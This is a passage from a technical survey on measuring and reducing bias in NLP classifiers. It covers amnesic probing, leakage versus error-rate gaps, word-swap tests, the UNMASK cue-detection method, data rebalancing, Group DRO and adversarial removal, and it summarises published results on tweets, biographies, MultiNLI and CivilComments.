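A probe that uses only the gender number classifies everybody's gender correctly, and its closest cases lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary between "woman" and "man". A probe that adds the gender and occupation numbers also classifies everybody correctly, and its closest cases are 1.41 away. Training methods that maximize this distance produce the second probe. Ordinary logistic training approaches the same solution if it runs long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate. The "gender" probe then depends as much on occupation as on gender.

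This undermines amnesic probing, a test that Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 to go beyond probing. Researchers repeatedly find the directions that a linear probe uses and delete them from the representation. If accuracy on the main task then drops, they infer that the classifier was using the attribute. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the 2021 finding that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, and describes a control that deletes the same number of random directions.

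In the invented example, deleting the probe's direction would set both numbers to zero for female nurses and male surgeons. A classifier that used only the occupation number could no longer tell these two groups apart, and its drop in accuracy would look like evidence that it had used gender. Deleting a random direction instead would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a random direction in a large representation rarely aligns with occupation.

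Kumar and colleagues checked this on real text. They trained "clean" classifiers on texts with only one value of the attribute, such as tweets by one gender, so the classifiers could not learn to link the attribute to the label and deletion should not have changed them. On MultiNLI, where the attribute was the presence of negation words, repeated deletion eventually reduced them to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all these classifiers used the attribute.

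As an alternative, they propose a score based on behaviour. It compares accuracy on the texts that break the training pattern with the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same texts:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of the clean classifier)|.

In the normal-distribution example, the classifier that uses dialect is right on 62% of the tweets that break the pattern and the content-only classifier is right on 84%, so the score is 0.26. On artificial sentences where the researchers could change the attribute directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the resulting change in the classifier's predictions. But the score depends on having a good clean classifier. Training on one group alone leaves fewer texts to learn from, and the resulting classifier may not work equally well for the other group.

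### Leakage compared with error gaps

Many remedies aim to reduce leakage in the hope of also shrinking error gaps. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested this by measuring both for eight training methods on the Moji tweets and on Bias in Bios. The table shows ordinary training and the two methods with the most extreme leakage. The gap is the root mean square TPR gap in percentage points.

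| Training method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Classifier receives the attribute as an input, with balanced training | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Training mixes the groups' representations together | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

The method with complete leakage had one of the smallest gaps on both datasets. This is plausible because a classifier may need information about the attribute to correct for it. The correction described in the theory section works only if the classifier can identify a tweet's dialect.

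Mixing the groups' representations reduced both leakage and the gap on the tweets, but on the biographies it reduced leakage by 22 points without narrowing the gap. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method works less well when there are many labels.

Across all the methods, the researchers report correlations between fairness of representation and fairness of prediction of 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on the biographies. These coefficients are rough because they come from five families of methods. The researchers drew 20,000 simulated points from each family, but these add no information about how other methods would behave. The individual counterexamples are better evidence, and they show that low leakage is neither necessary nor sufficient for small gaps.

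Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a pre-trained model's associations between groups and loaded words or job titles can occur independently of unequal performance across groups. In larger language models, An and colleagues compared how strongly the internal vectors for first names encoded gender with how the same names changed the predicted occupation. The vectors gave some indication of the biased predictions, but not consistently.

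### Swapping the words that name a group

Researchers can test whether a prediction depends on an attribute by changing the attribute in the text and running the classifier again. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) defines a version of this test that replaces one identity word with another, such as "gay" with "straight" in "Some people are gay", and requires the classifier's output to change by no more than a set tolerance. The definition covers only listed words, and the paper acknowledges that a text can refer to a group in more complex ways.

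Biographies suit this test because English pronouns are gendered. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gender indicators in each biography and looked for people whose occupation the classifier got right only after the swap. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) calls such edits flawed, because a biography with "he" in place of "she" keeps everything else that correlates with gender. The paper instead changes gender in the representation of the text, and finds that a linear classifier tended to mistake men in medicine for surgeons and men in education for professors.

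*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) shows how much the choice of test matters by measuring two gaps for every occupation in Bias in Bios. The usual TPR gap is the difference between the classifier's TPR on biographies of women and its TPR on biographies of men. The swap gap is the difference in TPR between two versions of the same biographies, one with female words and one with male words.

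In fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT, the swap gap was closer to zero than the TPR gap for nearly all occupations. In a few cases, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs.

Chen and colleagues traced the difference using a simpler classifier that adds up a weight for each word. They multiplied the weights of all explicit gender words by a chosen factor. Larger factors increased both gaps, and negative factors reversed their direction, so both measures respond to reliance on gender words. With a factor of zero, the classifier ignored these words, and the swap gap was zero for every occupation, but the TPR gap remained for most.

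The same classifier recognised female pastors more often than male ones, although its weights for female words counted against "pastor". Something else in the women's biographies must have outweighed those words. A swap test would therefore show a bias against women, while the TPR gap would show one against men.

Chen and colleagues interpret the remaining TPR gap as bias that works through features other than the listed words. Less typical biographies, the alternative explanation discussed earlier, would leave the same gap, and neither measure can distinguish between the two explanations. A zero swap gap therefore shows only that the classifier does not depend on the listed words.

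Swaps can also produce ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences. They are hardly possible for dialect, because no list of word pairs can turn an SAE tweet into a natural AAE one with the same meaning.

### Finding cues automatically and testing each one

Word swaps also require someone to guess in advance which words matter. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step and then tests whether a trained classifier depends on each cue.

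The process starts with a language model, GPT-4o, which reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a rule, a short line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example "the second sentence contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'". Another model helps check and repair the rules.

The program then runs every rule on a sample of 5,000 texts and tests whether the pattern occurs with a particular label more often than expected by chance, correcting for the number of rules tested. To pass, a pattern must raise the odds of the label by a factor of at least 1.5, and the result must hold on a separate set of texts. On MultiNLI, 625 candidates shrank to 172 distinct valid rules and then to the ten best.

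So far, the process measures only correlation in the data. The next step runs the classifier on texts that contain the cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier still predicts that label unusually often, the cue moves on to the main test.

For that test, GPT-4o edits each text as little as possible to make the rule false without changing the correct label. The program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the probability that the classifier gives the label associated with the cue before and after each edit. They count a cue as exploited if that probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant in a paired t-test.

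BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on the same MultiNLI training data. The table shows six of the ten cues. The odds ratio is the factor by which the cue raises the odds of the label.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | BERT exploits it | RoBERTa exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
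| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings in the two sentences | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
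| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used only six of those nine, although both models had seen the same correlations. Counting the cues in a dataset is therefore not enough to predict which ones a given model will use.

The evidence is weaker for two of the three cues. RoBERTa's result for "there … no" was almost exactly zero (p = 0.91), but the other two cues had p-values of 0.10 and 0.17 with only 75 and 47 edited pairs, so a small dependence could have gone unnoticed. The researchers tested three training runs of each model, but on the same edited sentences, so the repetition does not make up for the small number of edits.

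The last row in the table needs even more caution. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to argue that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model will exploit it, since the row has the highest odds ratio and neither model passed the test. But the test had only 27 pairs, and BERT's probability fell about as much as it did for cues that passed.

#### Identity words in toxic comments

RoBERTa's advantage disappeared on CivilComments. The process found ten cues in that dataset, six of which contain names of religious, racial or sexual groups, and both models relied on all ten. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 49 percentage points and RoBERTa's by 48. Removing religious keywords lowered both by 43. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 55.7% for RoBERTa and 59.0% for BERT. Better pre-training may weaken some shortcuts without weakening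 the link models learn between identity and toxicity.

These falls probably overstate the effect of each cue. The edit removed all of a comment's cues at once, so a comment that lost a group's name could also lose an insult. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured effects as upper bounds for each cue.

The training data also suggests that the true effects are smaller than the measured ones. By the counts given earlier, a mention of gay or lesbian people multiplies the odds of toxicity by 4.6. A classifier that gave the mention exactly that weight could change its probability by at most 36 points. Either BERT gives the terms more weight than the data justifies, or the edits removed other evidence of toxicity. In a stricter test on BERT that removed one cue and kept the others, nine of the ten cues still had a significant effect, so BERT does depend on identity words, though how much is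 uncertain.

#### What the edits can miss

The quality of the edits limits the method. One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. Even a good edit can change other features of the text, such as its length or tone.

In a test on film reviews, the filter found ten cues in each of two datasets, mostly words such as "terrible" and "superb". None of the 13 cues with enough examples had a significant effect on BERT, and the average change was below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the rest of the text still expressed the same opinion. The result therefore shows only that BERT does not need those particular words, and it may still use them.

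Because every cue must also fit into a line of code, the method cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, which would include much of what distinguishes a dialect. On CivilComments it recovered six of the eight standard identities without any labels for them, but missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava also use the rules as group labels in a remedy.

### Which test to rely on

When leakage and error rates disagree about a classifier that sorts people or their writing, error rates on correctly labelled texts should count most, because they describe what happens to those people. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a reviewer who approved classifiers by leakage would have rejected the one with nearly the smallest error-rate gaps on the tweets.

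Leakage matters more when organisations store text as vectors, share them and build new classifiers on them. Tang and colleagues warn that such vectors can reveal sensitive attributes and that unfairness can return when somebody reuses them for another task. A final layer that ignores dialect offers no protection if an engineer later retrains it on skewed tweets. If an attacker can recover a sensitive attribute from the vectors, that is sufficient reason for concern. Failure to recover it is only weak evidence that the vectors are safe, particularly if the attacker was a linear probe.

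Editing the text is the best of these tests for explaining why a classifier made a prediction, because it changes the suspected cause and shows the effect. It is most convincing when the attribute appears in a few replaceable words, such as pronouns and group names. It does not replace a comparison of error rates, because a classifier can give the same prediction after every swap and still miss the correct label more often for one group.

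Dialect is the hardest case to test because an attacker can easily detect it, but editing a tweet barely changes it. The most practical way to test whether a classifier uses dialect is therefore to train a second classifier without the skew and compare the two on tweets that don't fit the skewed association between dialect and label, as controlled experiments and the spuriousness score do.

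## Trials of rebalancing the training data

The simplest remedy for the association is to train on data without the skew. Rebalancing changes how much each training text counts so that each group makes up the same share of the texts under every label, which brings the attribute term in the log-odds formula to zero.

### Objectives and weights

Sort the training texts into cells, one for each combination of label y and group g. Let n(y, g) be the number of texts in a cell, n(y) the number with a label, n(g) the number from a group and n the total. If L(y, g) is the average loss in a cell, ordinary training minimises

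Σ [n(y, g) / n] × L(y, g),

so each cell influences the classifier in proportion to its size. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues set out four objectives that put a different factor in front of L(y, g). G is the number of groups and K the number of labels.

| Objective | Factor for each cell | What counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced demographics | n(y, g) / [G × n(g)] | The groups overall |
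| Conditional balance | n(y) / [G × n] | The groups within each label |
| Joint balance | 1 / [G × K] | All cells |
| Equal opportunity | As conditional balance for the advantaged label, as ordinary training for the other | The groups within the advantaged label |

The weight of a single text is the new factor divided by n(y, g)/n. In the 400/100/100/400 example, conditional balance gives each happy AAE and sad SAE tweet a weight of 500/(2 × 400) = 0.625, and each happy SAE and sad AAE tweet a weight of 500/(2 × 100) = 2.5. Every cell then has a total weight of 250. Joint balance gives the same weights here, while balanced demographics gives every tweet a weight of 1.

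The objectives give different weights when the classes are also uneven. In the mix with 810 happy AAE, 90 happy SAE, 10 sad AAE and 90 sad SAE tweets, conditional balance weights a sad AAE tweet nine times as heavily as a happy AAE one. Joint balance weights it 81 times as heavily because it also corrects the class imbalance.

Han and colleagues justify the equal-opportunity objective by noting that the loss on one group's positive texts approximates minus the logarithm of its true positive rate (TPR), so lowering both groups' losses with equal emphasis should bring the rates closer. This does not guarantee that the rates become equal. If only the happy tweets in the example are reweighted, AAE still counts as 250 happy and 100 sad tweets, and SAE as 250 and 400. The attribute term shrinks from ±1.39 to +0.92 for AAE and −0.47 for SAE. In the normal-distribution example, the TPR gap for "happy"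 would narrow from 33 points to 15. The problem disappears with many labels, because Han and colleagues treat each label in turn as the advantaged one, which turns their objective into conditional balance.

### Removing, repeating or reweighting texts

Developers can reach the same objective in three ways. Downsampling keeps 100 tweets from each cell and discards the other 600. Upsampling draws each tweet from the small cells four times as often. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 tweets and multiplies their losses by 0.625 or 2.5. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, the reweighted set is equivalent to about 640 equally weighted tweets, compared with 400 for the downsampled set.

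Han and colleagues tried downsampling and reweighting on Bias in Bios, with a small network on top of a frozen BERT encoder. They measured the gap between men and women as the root mean square difference in true positive rate.

| Objective | Method | Training texts | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Balanced demographics | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
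| Balanced demographics | Downsampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Joint balance | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Joint balance | Downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| Equal opportunity | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal opportunity | Downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |

Balancing demographics hardly helps, because the dataset as a whole is already close to half women. For their main comparison, Han and colleagues chose the better of reweighting and downsampling for each objective. Joint balance reached 74.7% accuracy with a gap of 7.4, and equal opportunity reached 79.4% with a gap of 9.7. They prefer equal opportunity as the better compromise. However, that comparison is between a reweighted classifier and a downsampled one. With reweighting for both, joint balance has a gap 6.5 points smaller and is only one point less accurate. With downsampling for both, equal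 opportunity is more accurate and fairer.

The sizes of the downsampled sets help explain this. Joint balance cuts all 56 cells to the size of the smallest, the roughly 90 female rappers, which leaves 5,000 biographies. Conditional balance has to keep each occupation's share of the total, so the most skewed occupation sets the limit. Only about 7% of dietitians are men, so a balanced set can keep at most 14% of the dietitians, and therefore at most 14% of all 257,000 biographies, or about 36,000. It is less clear why reweighting for equal opportunity lost 6.6 points of accuracy, since it also keeps the occupations' shares the same.

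On the Moji tweets, balancing raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% and cut the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points. Accuracy rose on the tweets but fell on the biographies partly because the tweets' test set has no skew, while the biographies' test set keeps the natural mix.

Whether a classifier can safely be given the group label also depends on the balance of its training data. Han and colleagues built a "gated" network that receives the dialect label and has a separate encoder for each dialect. After ordinary training on the skewed tweets, it had a gap of 65.2 points and an accuracy of 64.8%. The log-odds formula gives similar figures, a gap of 56 points and an accuracy of 67%, for a classifier that could label 76% of tweets correctly from content and always had the correct dialect. With balanced training, the gated network had a gap of 13.8 points and an accuracy of 74.9%, both better than with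 balanced training without the dialect label.

### Weights that change during training

The weights above depend only on counts, so a cell with difficult texts gets no more attention than an easy one of the same size. Other methods respond to how the classifier is doing. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and others introduced in 2019, solves

minimise over classifiers: max over q of Σ q(y, g) × L(y, g),

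where the weights q are non-negative and sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the cell with the highest loss. Suppose the losses in the running example are 0.2 for happy AAE, 0.5 for happy SAE, 0.9 for sad AAE and 0.5 for sad SAE. Ordinary training sees an average loss of 0.42, and Group DRO sees 0.9. During training the weights move gradually towards the cells that are doing worst.

FairBatch, which Roh and others published in 2021, aims directly at the TPR gap. It measures the gap of the partly trained classifier and adjusts how often training draws texts from each cell. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, instead add a penalty to the loss:

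L + λ Σ |L(y, g) − L(y)|,

where L(y) is the average loss for a label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two groups, one is always above the label's average and the other below it. The penalty therefore adds λ to the factor of the cell that is doing worse and subtracts λ from the factor of the cell that is doing better. With λ = 0.05, the happy SAE tweets would go from 0.10 to 0.15 and the happy AAE tweets from 0.40 to 0.35. A second version compares every cell with the overall average loss, which also pulls the labels towards each other.

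Shen and colleagues compared these methods with fixed balancing. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and weights every occupation equally, however rare.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: macro-F1 | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 40.2 | 82.2% | 76.0 | 16.7 |
| Downsampling | 76.2% | 15.0 | 78.5% | 67.7 | 9.2 |
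| Reweighting | 76.2% | 14.7 | 76.2% | 69.2 | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.8% | 15.4 | 81.8% | 75.1 | 10.8 |
| Penalty within labels | 75.0% | 10.8 | 81.5% | 72.1 | 12.8 |
| Penalty across all cells | 75.2% | 11.5 | 81.7% | 75.1 | 12.7 |

On the tweets, plain balancing removed nearly two thirds of the gap and gave the highest accuracy, and the adaptive methods narrowed the gap by only another 3 or 4 points. The adaptive methods are more attractive on the biographies, where FairBatch removed 5.9 points of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while reweighting removed 8.1 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0.

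A weakness of the penalty is that it can give a small cell a negative factor. If a cell holds 1% of the texts and the model is doing well on it, λ = 0.05 gives it a factor of −0.04, and training then pushes the model to do worse on it. Shen and colleagues tested the two halves of the penalty separately. Only raising the weights of lagging cells cut the biography gap to 9.0 points, while only lowering the weights of leading cells widened it to 19.2 and reduced macro-F1 to 53.2. They also found that FairBatch could not learn the tweet task from 1,000 tweets or fewer, whereas the penalties still worked.

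Subramanian and colleagues started from a method for class imbalance that requires a larger margin on rare labels. It subtracts C/n(y)^¼ from the score of the correct label before computing the loss, where C is a constant and n(y) is the number of training texts with label y. With 900 happy and 100 sad tweets, the margin for "sad" is 1.7 times the margin for "happy". The margin does not depend on group, so they account for groups in one of two ways. They either weight each text by (1 − β)/(1 − β^n(y,g)), where β = 0.9999 and n(y,g) is the number of texts with the same label and group, or penalise differences between the groups' average outputs.

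On tweets with balanced classes and an 80/20 skew, the average gap was 39 points with ordinary training, 33 with the cell weights and 7 with the penalty. The weights had little effect because their formula corrects imbalance less as cells grow. It gives a weight ratio of 3.9, close to full balance, for cells of 400 and 100 texts, but only 1.6 for cells of 40,000 and 10,000, the size of Moji's. When 90% of the tweets were happy, correcting for class size alone widened the gap, from 30 points with ordinary training to 38 for the margin with class weights.

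### Simple balancing compared with Group DRO

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether adaptive weights are worth the extra effort. They fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments with four cells and on MultiNLI, a sentence-pair dataset in which negation words are associated with the label "contradicts". They tuned every method with the same search over 50 settings.

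| Method | Worst-group accuracy, CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Class balance, resampling | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Class balance, downsampling | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Joint balance, resampling | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Joint balance, downsampling | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 78.0% |

On CivilComments, joint balance did at least as well as Group DRO, even when downsampling removed 81% of the comments. On MultiNLI, Group DRO was more than 8 points ahead. Only 7% of the pairs in MultiNLI contain the negation words, and downsampling to the smallest cell keeps about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that when the correlation is this mild, the loss of data outweighs the benefit of full balance.

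Their results also show why reweighting and downsampling can have different effects. Once a large network has fitted every training text, the losses are close to zero whatever their weights. There is an exact result for linear classifiers on separable data. Without regularisation, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights are used. Downsampling moves this boundary because it removes some of the texts that determine its position. When Idrissi and colleagues restricted the search to long training with weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 12 points for joint balancing by resampling and by 1.5 points for joint balancing by downsampling.

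Stopping training early makes resampling behave more like downsampling. A sample of 1,000 tweets from the running example, with 250 drawn from each cell with replacement, includes on average 92 of the 100 tweets in each small cell but only 186 of the 400 in each large one. With longer training, the classifier is trained on the same small-cell tweets repeatedly.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested class balancing, which needs no group labels, by training models until they had nearly fitted the training data. On CivilComments and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, upsampling the rare class or raising its weight improved worst-group accuracy early in training. The gain later vanished, and the models ended up no better than those trained without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the small group inside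 the rare class, such as blond men, because each of those examples came up so often. Well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a validation set with group labels.

Downsampling the common class avoided the collapse but lowered worst-group accuracy on a set of bird photographs. The common class there, land birds, includes 184 pictures taken over water, and cutting the class by a factor of 3.3 leaves about 56 of them. LaBonte and colleagues therefore downsample the common class part of the way, then upsample the rare class to make up the difference. This beat all three simpler methods on CivilComments and on the birds, but not on CelebA. They also found that larger pre-trained models generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were balanced appropriately. Some later methods rebalance only the data for the last layer, which takes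 far fewer group labels.

Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, tried going past equality. At each step they compute one gradient on a batch with the original skew and another on a less skewed batch, then extrapolate from the former through the latter. This amounts to training on a mix in which a group's share of a label is

share + c(β + 1) × (1/G − share),

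where c sets how much less skewed the second batch is and β, here, how far to extrapolate. When c(β + 1) is 1, the groups are equal. At 1.1, a group with 20% of a label's texts would count as 53%. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 74.7%, compared with 73.3% for resampling to equality, 70.6% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. A gain of about one point for two extra settings to tune is small, and the earlier biography experiments, in which fairness dropped once the mix passed equality, suggest that a large overshoot would do harm.

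### When balance leaves the association in place

Balanced counts make the label and the attribute independent in the training set, but they do not guarantee that a classifier stops using the attribute. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out when balancing does stop this. They weight each example by P(y)P(z)/P(y, z), where z is the attribute, which keeps the overall frequencies of labels and attributes the same. In the running example this again gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5. They tested four tasks that differ in what causes what. In three, a network sorts images of handwritten digits into low and high, with an added cue such as a patch of coloured noise. In the fourth, BERT predicts whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, and the cue is an artificial ending added to words such as "the" and "my".

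| Task | Training mix | Accuracy, same mix | Accuracy, no association | Worst group, no association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a separate cue | Skewed | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits with a separate cue | Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Helpful reviews | Classes balanced only | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Helpful reviews | Balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second cue | Balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
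| Digits with a mixed cue | Balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing the training data worked when the cue was separate from the digit. The digit determines the shape in the image, the cue has its own location, and the two are correlated only because of how the dataset was created. A probe could no longer recover the cue from the representation of a network trained on the balanced data.

In the reviews, by contrast, content causes the label, because readers judge a review after reading it. Balancing by label then disturbs relationships that were sound. Suppose 1,000 invented reviews, half thorough and half thin, are spread evenly over books and tools. Book readers find 90% of thorough reviews and 50% of thin ones helpful, while tool readers find 50% and 10% helpful. After balancing, thorough reviews make up about 40% of the weight for books and 60% for tools, although they were half of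 each before. Product type also still predicts helpfulness, though more weakly. Among thorough reviews, 79% of those for books are now helpful, compared with 70% of those for tools.

Balancing can interfere with other remedies. A penalty that forces equal average scores for books and tools is reasonable on the original reviews, where the two are equally thorough, but on the balanced reviews it removes real evidence. In Schrouff and colleagues' Amazon experiment, a moderate penalty made accuracy stable across different mixes after training on the original data, but less stable after training on the balanced data.

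They also conclude that balancing reduced accuracy on this task from 65.8% to 57.4%. That comparison is weak evidence because each model was tested on data with the same mix as its training data, so the artificial cue still helped the model trained on skewed data. On reviews without the association, the balanced model was 2.5 percentage points more accurate. The penalty experiment is stronger evidence, because models trained on the original data were more accurate than those trained on balanced data at similar penalty strengths.

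Balancing failed in the last two rows of the table. When a green cross in the image also correlates with both the label and the noise, balancing the label against the noise leaves the cross as a shortcut. With the mixed cue, the noise takes one colour if the digit is high or the attribute is present, and a second colour otherwise. Even in balanced data, the second colour occurs only with low digits, so it always indicates a low digit. A word like "bussin", which depends on both dialect and mood, poses the same problem in text. Penalising differences between groups markedly improved performance on the worst group with the mixed cue but reduced it to chance with the green cross.

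In 2019, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, by Wang and others, reported that balancing images by gender did not reduce bias amplification. Wang and others suspected unlabelled cues of this kind, which are the usual explanation for the result, and Schrouff and colleagues cite later work that confirms the suspicion. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced CelebA themselves, worst-group accuracy rose from 31% to 67%, still well below the average of 84%, and their follow-up tests suggested another confounding attribute. Hidden cues could also explain the gaps that remain on balanced tweets.

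#### Tiny and empty cells

Every balancing weight has n(y, g) in the denominator, so the weight is undefined for an empty cell and very large for each example in a tiny one. In the mix with 10 sad AAE tweets, joint balance gives each of them 2.5% of the total influence on the classifier. One wrong emoji label among the ten counts as much as 81 wrong labels among the happy AAE tweets. Adding attributes makes empty and tiny cells more common. Han and colleagues propose treating combinations of attributes as groups, which would give 224 cells for 28 occupations and three yes-or-no attributes.

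### Recovering from biased data

So far, making classifiers fairer has mostly reduced their accuracy on data with the natural mix. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that a fairness constraint can increase accuracy if the training data misrepresents one group. In their model, the best possible classifier accepts the same fraction p of both groups and is wrong about a share η of each. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population. Its training data loses positive examples at random, loses negative examples at random, or has some positives mislabelled as negative.

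Ordinary training can fail badly on such data. Suppose the best classifier would accept 60 people from the disadvantaged group, of whom 40 really are positive. If two thirds of the positives are missing from the data, about 13 positives and 20 negatives remain, so rejecting all of them looks like the better rule. An equal-opportunity constraint blocks that rule. A classifier that rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group has a TPR of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in the other group too, which would cause many errors. The best classifier still meets the constraint on the biased data, because whether a positive goes missing or gets the wrong label doesn't depend on how that classifier would classify it.

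Blum and Stangl show that the constrained classifier is the best one if the disadvantaged group is not too large and the labels are not too noisy. When that group is at most a third of the population and the label noise rate η is below a quarter, this holds for any amount of missing data and any mislabelling rate below 100%. Equalized odds recovers the best classifier when examples are missing but not when they are mislabelled, and demographic parity recovers it in neither case.

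Reweighting corrects for missing positives alone or wrong labels alone, but it can fail when several faults occur together. Suppose a group has 200 positives and 600 negatives. If two thirds of the negatives go missing and half the positives are mislabeled as negative, the data contain 100 apparent positives and 300 apparent negatives. A quarter are still labeled positive, so weights that correct the group's positive rate change nothing. But the people the best classifier would accept now have 100 positive and 100 negative labels, so ordinary training does not favor accepting them.

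The theorem assumes unlimited data and equal positive rates in the two groups. Equal rates are implausible for occupations, because the true shares of men and women differ. It is more plausible that tweets in different dialects are abusive at equal rates, and a harmless AAE tweet mislabeled "abusive" fits the theorem's model of label errors if "harmless" is the positive label. But the theorem also requires the errors to be random, and annotators who misread particular words make the same mistake on every tweet that contains them.

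### Adding texts instead of reweighting them

Another option is to add new texts to the small cells. For pronouns, this can be automated. In 2018, Zhao and others added a gender-swapped copy of the training data for a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Jigsaw's developers added real comments to even out the toxicity rates for identity words. Neither approach suits dialect, because swapping words does not produce a natural tweet and real examples of the missing kind may be scarce.

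Language models make it cheaper to write such texts. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, tested this on SNLI, which resembles MultiNLI but has sentence pairs that describe photographs. Word pairs such as "nobody is" occur in the second sentence only when the label is "contradicts". For each such cue, GPT-5-mini changed the correct label by making a small edit to the first sentence, leaving the second unchanged. Román Jaimes kept an edit only if two language models both approved it. Every cue then occurs equally often with two conflicting labels, so the data are balanced without weighting the examples.

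Román Jaimes then fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model. The main measure was consistency, the share of original-edited pairs for which the model got both versions right.

| Training | Accuracy on the original test | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then 29,262 originals and edits | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then the same, plus as many fresh originals each round | 88.4% | 81.0% |

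Training on the edited set alone made the model worse at the ordinary task. Mixing in a new random sample of the original data in each of the three rounds recovered most of that loss without reducing consistency. However, the same pipeline wrote both the training and test edits, so some of the gain may come from the model adapting to GPT-5-mini's editing style.

The trial did not involve social groups, and generating text about them carries an extra risk. A language model that writes biographies of female surgeons may add its own stereotypes. Proskurina and colleagues found that gender gaps grew when their model trained on biographies it had written itself. Keeping one half of a text fixed and changing only what determines the label, as Román Jaimes did, limits that risk.

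## Trials of adversarial removal

Unlike rebalancing, adversarial removal keeps the mix of training texts the same and changes the representation so that the classifier cannot use the sensitive attribute. During training, a second network, called the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors, while the encoder learns to produce vectors from which the adversary cannot predict it.

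### One training step

In the design that Elazar and Goldberg tested, the encoder h turns a tweet x into a vector h(x). A task classifier c predicts the mood y from this vector, and the adversary adv predicts the dialect z from the same vector. The adversary minimises its own loss, L(adv(h(x)), z). The encoder and the task classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ × L(adv(h(x)), z),

where λ sets how much weight the adversary's mistakes carry.

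A gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, lets ordinary gradient descent train the adversary and the encoder in the same step. The layer sits between the two. It leaves the vector unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, before the gradient reaches the encoder. Each update therefore adjusts the adversary to predict dialect better and the encoder to produce vectors that make those predictions worse.

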